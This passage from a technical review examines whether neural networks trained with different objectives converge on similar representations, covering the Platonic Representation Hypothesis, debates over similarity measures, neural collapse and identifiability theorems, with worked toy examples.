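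Izmailov and colleagues (2022) broadly confirmed the result in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. After last-layer retraining, features from ordinary training did about as well as features from methods designed to prevent shortcuts. Architecture and pretraining mattered more than the training method.

Pretraining limits what the Waterbirds result can show. Kirichenko and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, whose classes include many kinds of bird. The network may have learned its bird features there and kept them while it learned to rely on backgrounds. When Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a standard classifier on Waterbirds from scratch, it classified only about a third of the worst group correctly. The bird features may have been missing or may just have had too little weight, but the result is a reason not to assume that shortcut training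 by itself produces good features for the intended cue.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained networks were still susceptible to spurious correlations. A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so if a single feature responds to both the disease and the scanner, changing its weight can't separate the two.

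## Comparisons across many trained models

The claim that capable learners converge is about learners in general, so probing one network is not enough to test it. Researchers have measured the similarity of representations across dozens of models that different groups trained for different tasks. The results include the best evidence so far against strong purpose-relativity, though researchers still dispute how much the models have in common.

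### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and under the hypothesis, models trained on either learn to represent the world that produced both.

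Like the strong natural abstraction hypothesis, it predicts that models differ less as they become more capable. But it concerns how a model arranges all its inputs relative to one another, not which individual abstractions the model forms, so evidence for one hypothesis isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Second, larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. The third reason supports their conclusion less than the others do, because the planted-cue experiments showed that networks can converge just by sharing this tendency.

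They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. A contrastive network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions, so a network trained on either will learn the same similarities.

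Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases. The proof also holds the objective fixed, because every learner treats observations close in time as positive pairs. With SimCLR's positive pairs, the same formula would give similarities that depend on which image alterations the designer chose.

As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues compared representations of colours from language models with representations they calculated from how often colours occur together in photographs. Both roughly matched how similar people perceive colours to be.

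### Measuring agreement between models

Two networks rarely have matching units, so researchers can't compare their activity unit by unit. They compare how the networks arrange the same inputs. Huh and colleagues mainly use *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each input, they find the k inputs that each network represents most similarly to it, and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = (1/m) × Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

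Here m is the number of inputs, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of input i's k nearest neighbours in networks A and B. The table gives an invented example with six pictures and k = 2. Network A groups the pictures mostly by kind of object, and network B gives more weight to surface texture.

| Picture | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, elephant | Dog, boulder | 1 |
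| Dog | Cat, elephant | Cat, elephant | 2 |
| Elephant | Cat, dog | Boulder, dog | 1 |
| Boulder | Elephant, lorry | Elephant, cat | 1 |
| Car | Lorry, boulder | Lorry, boulder | 2 |
| Lorry | Car, boulder | Car, elephant | 1 |

The networks share 8 of 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.67. Two unrelated networks would score k / (m − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours counted for each picture and m is the number of pictures. This chance level is 0.4 here, and it would be lower with more pictures and the same k.

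The other common measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each network, researchers make a table of how similar every pair of inputs is, and centre the table so that its rows and columns average zero. If A_ij and B_ij are the entries of the two centred tables, then

CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² × Σ B_ij²)

with each sum running over all pairs. CKA is 1 when the tables are identical or differ only in scale. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest, whereas CKA depends on all the similarities. If one network stretched large distances more than small ones but kept them in the same order, it would still have the same neighbours as before, but its CKA with the original could fall well below 1.

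### Better models are more alike

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by their performance on the VTAB collection of visual tasks, then measured the average neighbour overlap within each group. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The strong natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this, but strong purpose-relativity doesn't obviously predict it, since the models had different training objectives.

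However, "better" here means better at tasks people chose. The models that resemble one another are therefore the ones that serve the same range of human purposes well, even if they were trained with different loss functions.

Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, most of which had been trained without images. They then checked whether the two kinds of model represented the same picture-caption pairs as similar to each other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its similarities matched those of the vision models. The two kinds of model had different inputs as well as different objectives, so a shared architecture or a shared set of photographs can't easily explain the trend.

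The agreement was still small, with the score reaching only 0.16 for 1,024 captioned pictures and k = 10. On average, the models shared 1.6 of each picture's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. Some of it comes from details missing from the captions, which a language model can't learn from them, and more detailed captions gave higher scores.

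### Correcting for size

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić questioned in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* whether some of the trend came from the measures themselves. They show that the width and depth of large models both inflate similarity scores. When a layer has many units (its width) and there are few test inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated representations. Depth inflates scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck.

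To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores two models can get without any real correspondence. The researchers set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of these scores exceed, and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

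with negative values set to zero. If a pair of models scored 0.50 and its threshold was 0.40, for example, its calibrated score would be 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Even where the models had the same inputs nearby, the distances to those inputs differed. They concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

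They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on neighbour overlap and reported only a very weak trend with CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Calibration therefore left Huh and colleagues' main evidence in place, but removed much of the support for the stronger claim that models come to arrange their representations in the same way overall.

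### Larger test sets

In April 2026, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues challenged the neighbour evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They tested models on up to a million captioned pictures and found that neighbour overlap fell sharply unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the number of pictures. They concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a photographed dog may include other animals. In a very large one, they may all be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and the two kinds of model may no longer agree on which ten are closest.

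They also objected that agreement fell when each picture could match several captions and each caption several pictures, as happens outside test collections. They added that the trend for better language models to agree more with vision models did not continue in newer language models. In their view, models trained on pictures and models trained on text may learn equally rich but different representations of the world.

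Matching several pictures with several captions doesn't always reduce agreement between models, though. *Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) found much stronger agreement when it averaged the representations of several pictures of a concept, and of several captions for it, than when it used single pairs. Both results could be right, because averaging removes details peculiar to one picture or caption. Models could then have similar representations of dogs in general but different representations of a particular photograph of a dog.

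In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues traced at least part of the collapse to the measure in *From Plato to Aristotle*. With k fixed at 10, adding pictures brings the tenth neighbour closer, so models must agree about finer differences to score the same overlap. When they increased a test collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures without changing k, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap hardly changed when k grew with the collection.

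The chance level fell even faster than the score. With 256 pictures, chance was 0.039 and the models scored a little over twice that. With 16,384, chance was 0.0006 and they scored about 14 times that. The models therefore agree more than chance would predict even on large collections, though their low scores there show that they disagree about most close neighbours.

Agreement also depends on the models and settings. Shi and colleagues obtained an overlap of 0.43 between one vision model and one language model designed to represent whole sentences. They used the last layers, centred the representations and averaged five captions per picture. The score isn't directly comparable with the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported, but it suggests that a single low score is weak evidence of how much models could agree.

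### Shared relations and shared distances

CKA differs from neighbour overlap in that it takes distant pairs into account and uses numerical similarities instead of lists of neighbours. Either difference could explain the loss of the CKA trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by comparing *minimum spanning trees*. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links, so it includes some links between distant groups. Two models can share a link even if its length differs between them.

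After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. concluded that the shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods. But the tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi et al. found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models, so the tree mostly repeats what neighbour overlap already measures. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi et al. could not establish that this sharing increased with model size.

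You and colleagues then asked whether models also agree on distances. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, each relative to the model's own range of distances. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. About 85 per cent of the models' agreement on neighbours and links remained with τ at 1, between 35 and 39 per cent at 0.1, and less than 6 per cent at 0.01. Agreement also increased less with model size as the test became stricter.

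The last of these settings is very strict, because two distances that differ by 1 per cent get a weight of 0.37. A uniform difference of about 17 per cent could produce the result at τ = 1. The study therefore shows that the models' distances don't match exactly, but not that they are unrelated. The fading trend is more informative because it suggests that, as models get larger, they become similar in which inputs they represent as related faster than in how far apart they place those inputs.

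### Whether global convergence remains open

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they test claims of different strength. Two models with the same distances between inputs must also have the same ordering of those distances, and two with the same ordering must have the same list of neighbours for every input, but neither implication holds in reverse. The Platonic hypothesis predicts matching distances, but its main evidence concerns neighbours, so neither a high neighbour overlap nor a low CKA is enough on its own to show whether the hypothesis is true.

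They also think Gröger and colleagues' calibration may have removed a real trend. Its threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair where the models agree most. If chance scores rise quickly with model size, calibrating the highest score can remove a real increase. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, in four families of language models.

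| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that it is still an open question whether models converge on the whole arrangement.

However, their results are not strong evidence for such convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each. The BLOOMZ trends depended on a routine step that cuts off extreme activation values. Without it, both CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layers fell as the language models grew. In 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the two models differed not only in how much they stretched distances but also in which pairs of inputs were further apart.

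### Two contrastive losses on the same pictures

All these comparisons use models that other people had trained. Shi and colleagues also trained their own, in an experiment that bears more directly on purpose-relativity. They trained small CNNs of the same design on the same images from the CIFAR-5m dataset, some with InfoNCE and others with a spectral contrastive loss, which rewards the same kind of matching with a different formula.

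The researchers expected agreement on neighbours and on the order of distances, and disagreement only on the distances themselves. They based this prediction on a theorem for an idealised version of the two losses, and preregistered it (recorded it before running the experiment). They trained 64 networks with each loss and compared them on 2,048 new pictures. The table shows the average neighbour overlap after training on 500,000 pictures, with k = 10.

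| Pair of networks | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|
| Both trained with InfoNCE | 0.715 |
| Both trained with the spectral loss | 0.640 |
| One trained with each | 0.313 |
| Expected by chance | 0.005 |

Shi and colleagues compared networks on ten criteria, including neighbours, the order of distances, spanning trees and CKA, and did not find the predicted agreement. On all ten, every pair of networks with different losses differed more than every pair with the same loss. This was also true after training on only 50,000 pictures, although pairs with the same loss then failed to agree reliably on several criteria. The theorem held in a simulation that met its assumptions, but the learners needed about 17 billion examples to agree on the order of the distances between eight inputs.

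Of the comparisons with pretrained and newly trained models in these studies, this one isolates the loss best, and it counts against the idea that the same data lead to the same representation whatever the loss. But both losses reward matching altered copies of a picture, so few people would say they serve different purposes. Shi and colleagues also compared InfoNCE networks whose losses differed only in temperature, a single number in the formula. These networks failed to agree on nine of the ten criteria. The researchers suspect that the spectral loss may behave much like InfoNCE at a third temperature.

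The experiment therefore shows that representations are sensitive to details of the loss, including ones with no obvious connection to the network's purpose. A defender of convergence can also point out that the networks were small and had learned one narrow task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis is about large models that can do many tasks. Even networks trained with different losses shared more than 60 times as many neighbours as expected by chance.

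### Surveys by objective, and features that models share

Surveys of pretrained models can show whether the effect of the objective extends beyond small networks. *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, by Ciernik and colleagues, sorts models by how they were trained, and Bangachev and colleagues cite it as showing that models with more similar objectives are more alike. As its title indicates, the survey is about consistency, meaning whether two models that are similar on one collection of pictures are also similar on another. A high similarity score on a single collection doesn't guarantee this, and most of the dispute over the Platonic hypothesis has used one collection of Wikipedia pictures.

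CLIP shows more directly how a change of objective can affect a large model. In the comparison by Huh and colleagues, CLIP models' representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were, as expected after training on captions. This similarity was lower in CLIP models fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. The same kind of fine-tuning also lowered a CLIP transformer's shape bias. Fine-tuning changes the training images as well as the objective, so the new objective may not explain the whole effect.

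Other methods look for shared features rather than a shared arrangement. In *model stitching*, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trainable layer and check whether the combined network still works. Huh and colleagues describe two such studies. One successfully stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, and found that early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. The other found that networks trained without labels could be stitched well to supervised ones. These results agree with the earlier finding by Kornblith, Chen and colleagues that changing the loss visibly affected only the last few layers.

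Successful stitching shows that the later network can use what the earlier one encodes. It doesn't show that the two networks arrange pictures in the same way, because the trainable layer can rearrange the features. The two networks in Shi and colleagues' experiment could have low neighbour overlap and still pass a stitching test.

Dravid and colleagues found individual units, which they call Rosetta Neurons, that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Huh and colleagues see these as a common dictionary that every model learns independently, a reading that fits the weak natural abstraction hypothesis. But the search selects for units that match, so finding them doesn't show what share of each network they make up.

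Bangachev and colleagues looked for a common dictionary of features across vision and language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For example, a picture of a tiger might activate features for "furry" and "striped". The models were often more similar in these sparse features than in their original representations.

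Their explanation is that an object's attributes are the same for every model, but each model represents them with different strengths and directions, depending on its architecture, data and objective. Two models would then mostly give an input the same closest neighbours, which share many of its attributes, but the distances between inputs could differ. This would account for much of the 2026 evidence and would let both weak theses be true, because models would share features but weight them differently, depending partly on the objective. The experiments support the shared features better than they support any particular cause of the different weights, because the models differed in much more than their objectives.

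### Brains and human judgments

Comparing a neural network with a brain is a harder test of convergence than comparing two networks, because brains are made of different material and developed without ImageNet labels. Huh and colleagues cite several studies that found substantial similarities between representations in networks and brains. They also cite research in which networks' measures of similarity between pictures were much like people's judgments, even when the networks weren't trained to imitate human perception.

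Researchers disagree about why networks match the brain. One explanation is that networks and brains solve the same tasks. Antonello and Huth suggest instead that the particular task matters less than how general the representation is. According to Huh and colleagues, Conwell and colleagues (2022) showed that training data play a large role in how well a model matches the brain. If so, a survey comparing supervised and self-supervised models has to use models trained on the same images.

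The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If scale and competence push models towards a representation that brains share, larger and better models should match brain recordings more closely. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* examines which individual pictures produce agreement, which an average over many pictures can't show. Its starting point is that agreement among networks predicts agreement with brains.

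Even a close match between brains and networks could arise either because the world favours certain categories or because both serve similar purposes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that evolution honed human vision for tasks such as locating and recognising objects, and that people train networks for the same tasks. The texture bias of CORnet-S also showed that a high score for similarity to the brain doesn't guarantee that a network uses the same cues as people.

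### What public models have in common

Surveys are limited to existing models, which differ in size, architecture, data and objective all at once. Grouping them by objective can't isolate the objective's effect if, for example, most caption-trained models were also trained on more data. Comparing good models with bad ones has the same problem, because good models tend to be larger and trained on more data.

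The models also tend to be trained on similar data. Public vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models from text that people chose to write, so both datasets reflect what people find worth noticing. Agreement between a vision model and a language model may therefore reflect the structure of the world, or the human interests that shaped both datasets. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in the models' design, since researchers often try to imitate human performance and the available hardware favours certain architectures.

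Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. They attribute this to noise, because a model learns a word less precisely when it has seen fewer examples. That explanation is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that more data bring every model closer to the same representation. But models would show the same pattern if they were only converging on common habits of human writing. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing capable models trained on data from different sources, such as photographs taken by people and images recorded automatically by cameras on robots or animals' collars.

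Some critics accept that models learn similar representations but reject the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls it unmotivated, while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the similarity may reflect spurious correlations.

The evidence also covers a limited range of purposes. Huh and colleagues report less convergence in robotics, where models have had less varied data, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems trained to do well at many tasks. They say a system built for one task may do better with a shortcut, or even with a representation detached from reality. So neither the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals nor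 an ImageNet classifier that relies on texture is a counterexample to their hypothesis.

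## Mathematical results on what an objective keeps and discards

We can isolate the effect of the objective, which surveys can't do, by imagining a world small enough that we can hold everything else fixed and calculate what each objective rewards.

### A world with two cues

Every picture in this world has the shape of a cat or an elephant, with equal probability, and is labelled by that shape. Its texture is either fur or wrinkled skin. The texture matches the shape in 90 per cent of pictures, so one cat in ten has wrinkled skin and one elephant in ten has fur.

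Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an uncertainty of one bit, and in general

uncertainty = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. The shape is worth 1 bit. Someone who knows the shape can guess the texture with 90 per cent accuracy, which leaves −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits of uncertainty. A whole picture therefore contains 1.469 bits. The same sum applies in reverse, so someone who knows only the texture has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the shape.

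The table shows how many of the bits that each objective needs are missing when a network keeps only some of this information.

| The network keeps | Classification | Generative | Contrastive, texture randomised | Contrastive, shape randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.469 | 1 | 1 |
| Texture only | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape only | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

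Classification needs 1 bit of information. A network that keeps only texture can get 90 per cent of the labels right, but its loss can't fall below 0.469 bits. A network that keeps both shape and texture does as well as one that keeps only shape, so keeping texture alongside shape neither lowers nor raises the loss.

A full generative model must account for all 1.469 bits. It also has to learn how the cues are correlated, because a model that treated them as two independent coin flips would have a loss of 2 bits.

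The augmentation determines which features the best contrastive network keeps. If it repaints every copy with fur or wrinkles at random, the two copies of a picture have only their shape in common, so only shape helps to match them. A network that also kept texture would lose no information, which is why the bottom row shows zero, but the random textures would raise the InfoNCE loss, as random colours do. The best network therefore ignores texture. If the augmentation randomises shape instead, the best network keeps only texture, and a classifier built on its features would mislabel one picture in ten.

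Now suppose that texture matches shape in every picture. Either cue alone then supplies the one bit of information in the label. A rule based on shape and a rule based on texture both have zero loss, and more pictures of the same kind would not separate them. The rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, such as a preference for simple rules. Randomly repainting the textures would still separate the two cues, because it creates pictures that the collection lacks, such as wrinkled cats. The person who chooses this augmentation adds information that the labels don't contain.

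These sums don't account for how hard each bit is to extract. The planted-cue experiments found that networks can rely on an easy cue even when a harder one would give a lower loss. The proportions also differ in real photographs. One of ImageNet's 1,000 labels carries at most about 10 bits, and nearly everything else in a photograph is detail not included in the label.

### Neural collapse in classifiers

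In the toy world, a classifier may discard texture but doesn't have to. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that real classifiers do discard differences within a class if training continues for long enough. They kept training networks that already classified almost every training picture correctly. The loss can still fall at this stage, because the network can become more confident. Four things happened in the last layer of features, just before the output:

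- Pictures of the same class moved towards a single point, the class average.
- The class averages moved to equal distances from the overall centre, with the same angle between every pair.
- The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's answer became whichever class had the nearest average.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the centre of all the averages, approaches −1/(C − 1). If there are only two classes, their averages end up on opposite sides of the centre, and if there are 1,000, any two averages end up almost exactly at right angles.

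In the toy world, complete collapse would put furry and wrinkled cats at the same point, and no probe on that layer could tell them apart. If the labels named the texture instead, furry cats would join furry elephants. The equal angles between classes depend on the list of labels, not on how similar the things are, so the class for Persian cats would end up as far from the class for tabbies as from the class for teapots.

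Neural collapse is mainly an experimental finding. Papyan and colleagues proved that if classes shrink to points and their averages take up this symmetrical arrangement, an optimal output layer must line up with the averages and choose the nearest one. The proof assumes this arrangement, and the evidence that training produces it comes from experiments on 480 networks from three architectural families, across seven datasets including ImageNet.

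The training conditions were less ordinary. Every class had the same number of pictures, the researchers used no augmentation, and training on ImageNet lasted 300 passes through the data. ImageNet training usually crops pictures at random and often stops before the network has fitted nearly all of them. Stopping then can be sensible, because two of the three ImageNet networks were less accurate on new pictures at the end of training than when they had first fitted the training pictures, although accuracy rose in almost all the other cases.

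The collapse result also describes only the training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the original finding but reported that the features of new pictures did not collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network may therefore map all its training pictures of cats to one point and still have features that show whether a new cat is wrinkled. Even if those features do collapse, its earlier layers may keep the difference, as the probes of ImageNet networks found.

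### What augmentation leaves unchanged

The contrastive half of the toy calculation has a general counterpart. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, suppose that a set of hidden variables, called latents, generates each picture. They call the latents that augmentation never changes *content* and those that it may change *style*. Their main theorem is about an encoder g that minimises

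average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x′ are the original and the altered copy. The squared distance is small when both get the same representation, which removes anything that depends on style. H is the entropy of the representations, which is high when they spread out evenly. Without this term, the encoder could represent every picture identically. With it, the encoder does best by keeping every difference in content. The theorem states that the result is an invertible function of the content, so it contains all the information about the content and none that comes from style alone.

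Content and style may be correlated, as shape and texture are in the toy world. The theorem's other assumptions are stricter:

- A smooth, invertible process turns latents into pictures.
- The latents vary continuously, and almost every combination of values is possible.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, including by small amounts.
- The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables.
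- Training finds the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

The toy world violates the second assumption because each of its cues has only two values. Real training meets none of the five assumptions exactly. InfoNCE approaches this kind of loss as the number of negative pairs grows, but batches are finite. Nobody knows how many content variables a photograph has, and the process that generates it can't be inverted when one object blocks another from view.

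von Kügelgen and colleagues tested how much these violations matter with computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon. They trained a ResNet-18 with InfoNCE and then tried to predict the known latents from its representation. Some runs used ordinary augmentations. In others, the researchers changed the latents themselves and generated the picture again, which fits the theorem better.

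| How the two copies differ | Object class identified | Background colour predicted (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.02 |
| New positions and colours, picture generated again | 100% | 0.02 |

Random guessing would identify the object 14 per cent of the time (one in seven), so with small crops alone the network learned nothing usable about the object. It had matched the copies by background colour. Adding colour distortion reversed the result, although the loss formula and original pictures stayed the same.

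The theorem is a better guide to what augmentation removes than to what a network will keep. It correctly predicts that colour distortion removes colour. It also predicts that the network should keep the object's class in every row, because none of the alterations changes the class, but this prediction fails for two of the ordinary augmentations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons: augmentations change many latents together, they can introduce variation that the original pictures don't have, and class is a discrete variable.

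The theorem also defines "content" only by what the augmentation leaves unchanged, so von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular caution when augmenting medical images.

### What the data alone leave open

Suppose a learner has only the toy pictures, without labels or augmentations, and tries to describe them by separate, independent factors. It could use the shape and whether the texture matches it, which are independent because the match rate is 90 per cent for both cats and elephants. It could also use the texture and whether the shape matches it, which are independent too. Both descriptions use two factors with the same probabilities and reproduce the collection exactly, so no number of pictures could favour one over the other.

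*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version for continuous factors. A representation is *disentangled* if it separates the factors that generated the data, for example by giving each its own unit. The theorem states that for any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets mix all the original factors but produce the same distribution of data. The simplest case is two independent variables with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread. Rotating the axes by almost any angle gives two new variables that are also independent and have bell-shaped distributions, but each is a blend of the original two.

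The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and that the learner has only the distribution of the pictures, with no preference between ways of generating pictures from factors. Real training never meets the second condition, because every network has an inductive bias, and most training also uses labels or augmentations. So the theorem doesn't predict that real networks will learn different factors. But if they learn the same ones, something besides the distribution of the pictures must have contributed.

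Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), is a comparable result about similarity. The toy world has four kinds of picture: furry cats, wrinkled cats, furry elephants and wrinkled elephants. If any rule that picks out some, all or none of these kinds counts as a property, there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, including "cat", "furry" and "either a furry cat or a wrinkled elephant". Any two different kinds share four of them, so a furry cat has as many properties in common with a wrinkled elephant as with a wrinkled cat. With n kinds, any two different kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By this count, the ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

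Watanabe's theorem depends on counting every property equally, which no trained network does. A network's architecture makes some properties easier to compute than others, and its loss rewards only some of them. The theorem shows that judging similarity requires some weighting of properties, but it leaves open whether the weights come from purpose or from something else.

### Training that recovers the underlying variables

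Other theorems identify conditions under which training does recover the latents. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves one for InfoNCE. The theorem avoids the problem of equally good descriptions because positive pairs add information about which pictures have similar latents.

They imagine the latents of each picture as a point on a sphere, usually one with many dimensions. Pictures are spread evenly over the sphere. The other half of a positive pair is a random point nearby, with every direction equally likely. An unknown process turns points into pictures and never gives two points the same picture. The proof has three steps:

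1. With unlimited negative pairs, InfoNCE measures how far the network's implied probabilities for the other half of each pair are from the true ones. It is lowest when they match.
2. They match only if the network's similarity scores reproduce the true similarity between points, up to a constant factor.
3. A map of a sphere that preserves all these similarities can only be a rotation or a reflection.

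The network has then recovered every latent, though its axes may point in different directions. In ten-latent simulations that met the assumptions, a linear fit from the network's features explained 99.4 per cent of the variation in the true latents. It still explained at least 98 per cent in the simulations that broke assumptions about how latents and pairs are distributed. Recovery failed when the pictures as a whole clustered more tightly than the two pictures in a pair, because positive pairs then looked no more alike than negative ones.

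Photographs are unlikely to meet the assumption about pairs, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. Standard augmentation may change an object's colour completely while leaving its species unchanged, rather than shifting every latent equally in all directions. This difference explains why their theorem doesn't contradict the one about content and style. Matching copies requires information about every latent if augmentation shifts each one a little, but any latents it randomises completely can't help. Which theorem is closer to a given case depends on how much the designer chooses to alter each latent.

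Recovery up to rotation also allows a single unit to mix latents. A unit could respond to three parts shape and two parts texture, and the theorem would still hold. Zimmermann and colleagues also show that training can recover individual latents, except for their order, sign and scale. This result requires the latents to fill a convex region, such as a box, and the loss to use the right measure of distance, which can't be ordinary straight-line distance. Choosing that loss requires some prior knowledge of how the pictures arise.

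For supervised training, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove a comparable theorem. Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss. The latents z again lie on a sphere, but now each class has a centre v, and pictures of the class scatter around it with a concentration κ. For two equally common classes a and b, the true odds at any point are

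log [P(a | z) / P(b | z)] = κ × (v_a − v_b) · z

The dot product multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds the results. Minimising cross-entropy makes the network's probabilities equal to the true ones, so its outputs must reproduce the true odds between classes. The odds between two classes fix the picture's position, z, along the direction between their centres. If these directions span the whole space, together they fix z completely, and the network's features are a linear function of z.

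Recovering a latent space of d dimensions requires at least d + 1 classes. Training on the toy world's two labels therefore can't recover two independent latents, whereas training on 1,000 labels might recover hundreds. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an almost arbitrary classification task is enough, and extend the result to a task in which every training picture has its own label. The choice of task can't be completely arbitrary, because the classes must vary along every latent that the network is to recover.

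The theorem says that a classifier keeps differences within a class, whereas neural collapse removes them. The results differ because the theorem's classes overlap. Any point on the sphere could belong to any class, with different probabilities, so a perfect classifier must represent where a picture lies to assign the right probabilities. Collapse occurs when a network fits definite labels with growing confidence, and position within a class no longer matters. Simulations by Reizinger and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. With five-dimensional latents and 100 classes, a linear fit explained 99.8 per cent of the variation at moderate concentration, but only 65.5 per cent when the classes were five times as concentrated. With 20 dimensions at moderate concentration, it explained 82.1 per cent.

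Few photographs of teapots could equally well be photographs of dogs, so ImageNet is probably closer to the concentrated case. The true latents of photographs are unknown, so Reizinger and colleagues used a substitute, ImageNet-X, in which people annotated properties such as shape, texture and brightness. Linear probes on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer predicted most of these properties significantly better than chance, but some, such as brightness, could also be read from untrained networks or raw pixels. The test is evidence that classifiers encode more than their labels require, but not that they recover all the latents of a photograph.

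If a contrastive network and a classifier both met these conditions for the same latents, their features would differ only by a linear map, despite their different objectives. The strong natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement. Their neighbour overlap could still be low, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. The agreement would also depend on labels and augmentations that both happen to bring out every latent.

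### Natural latents

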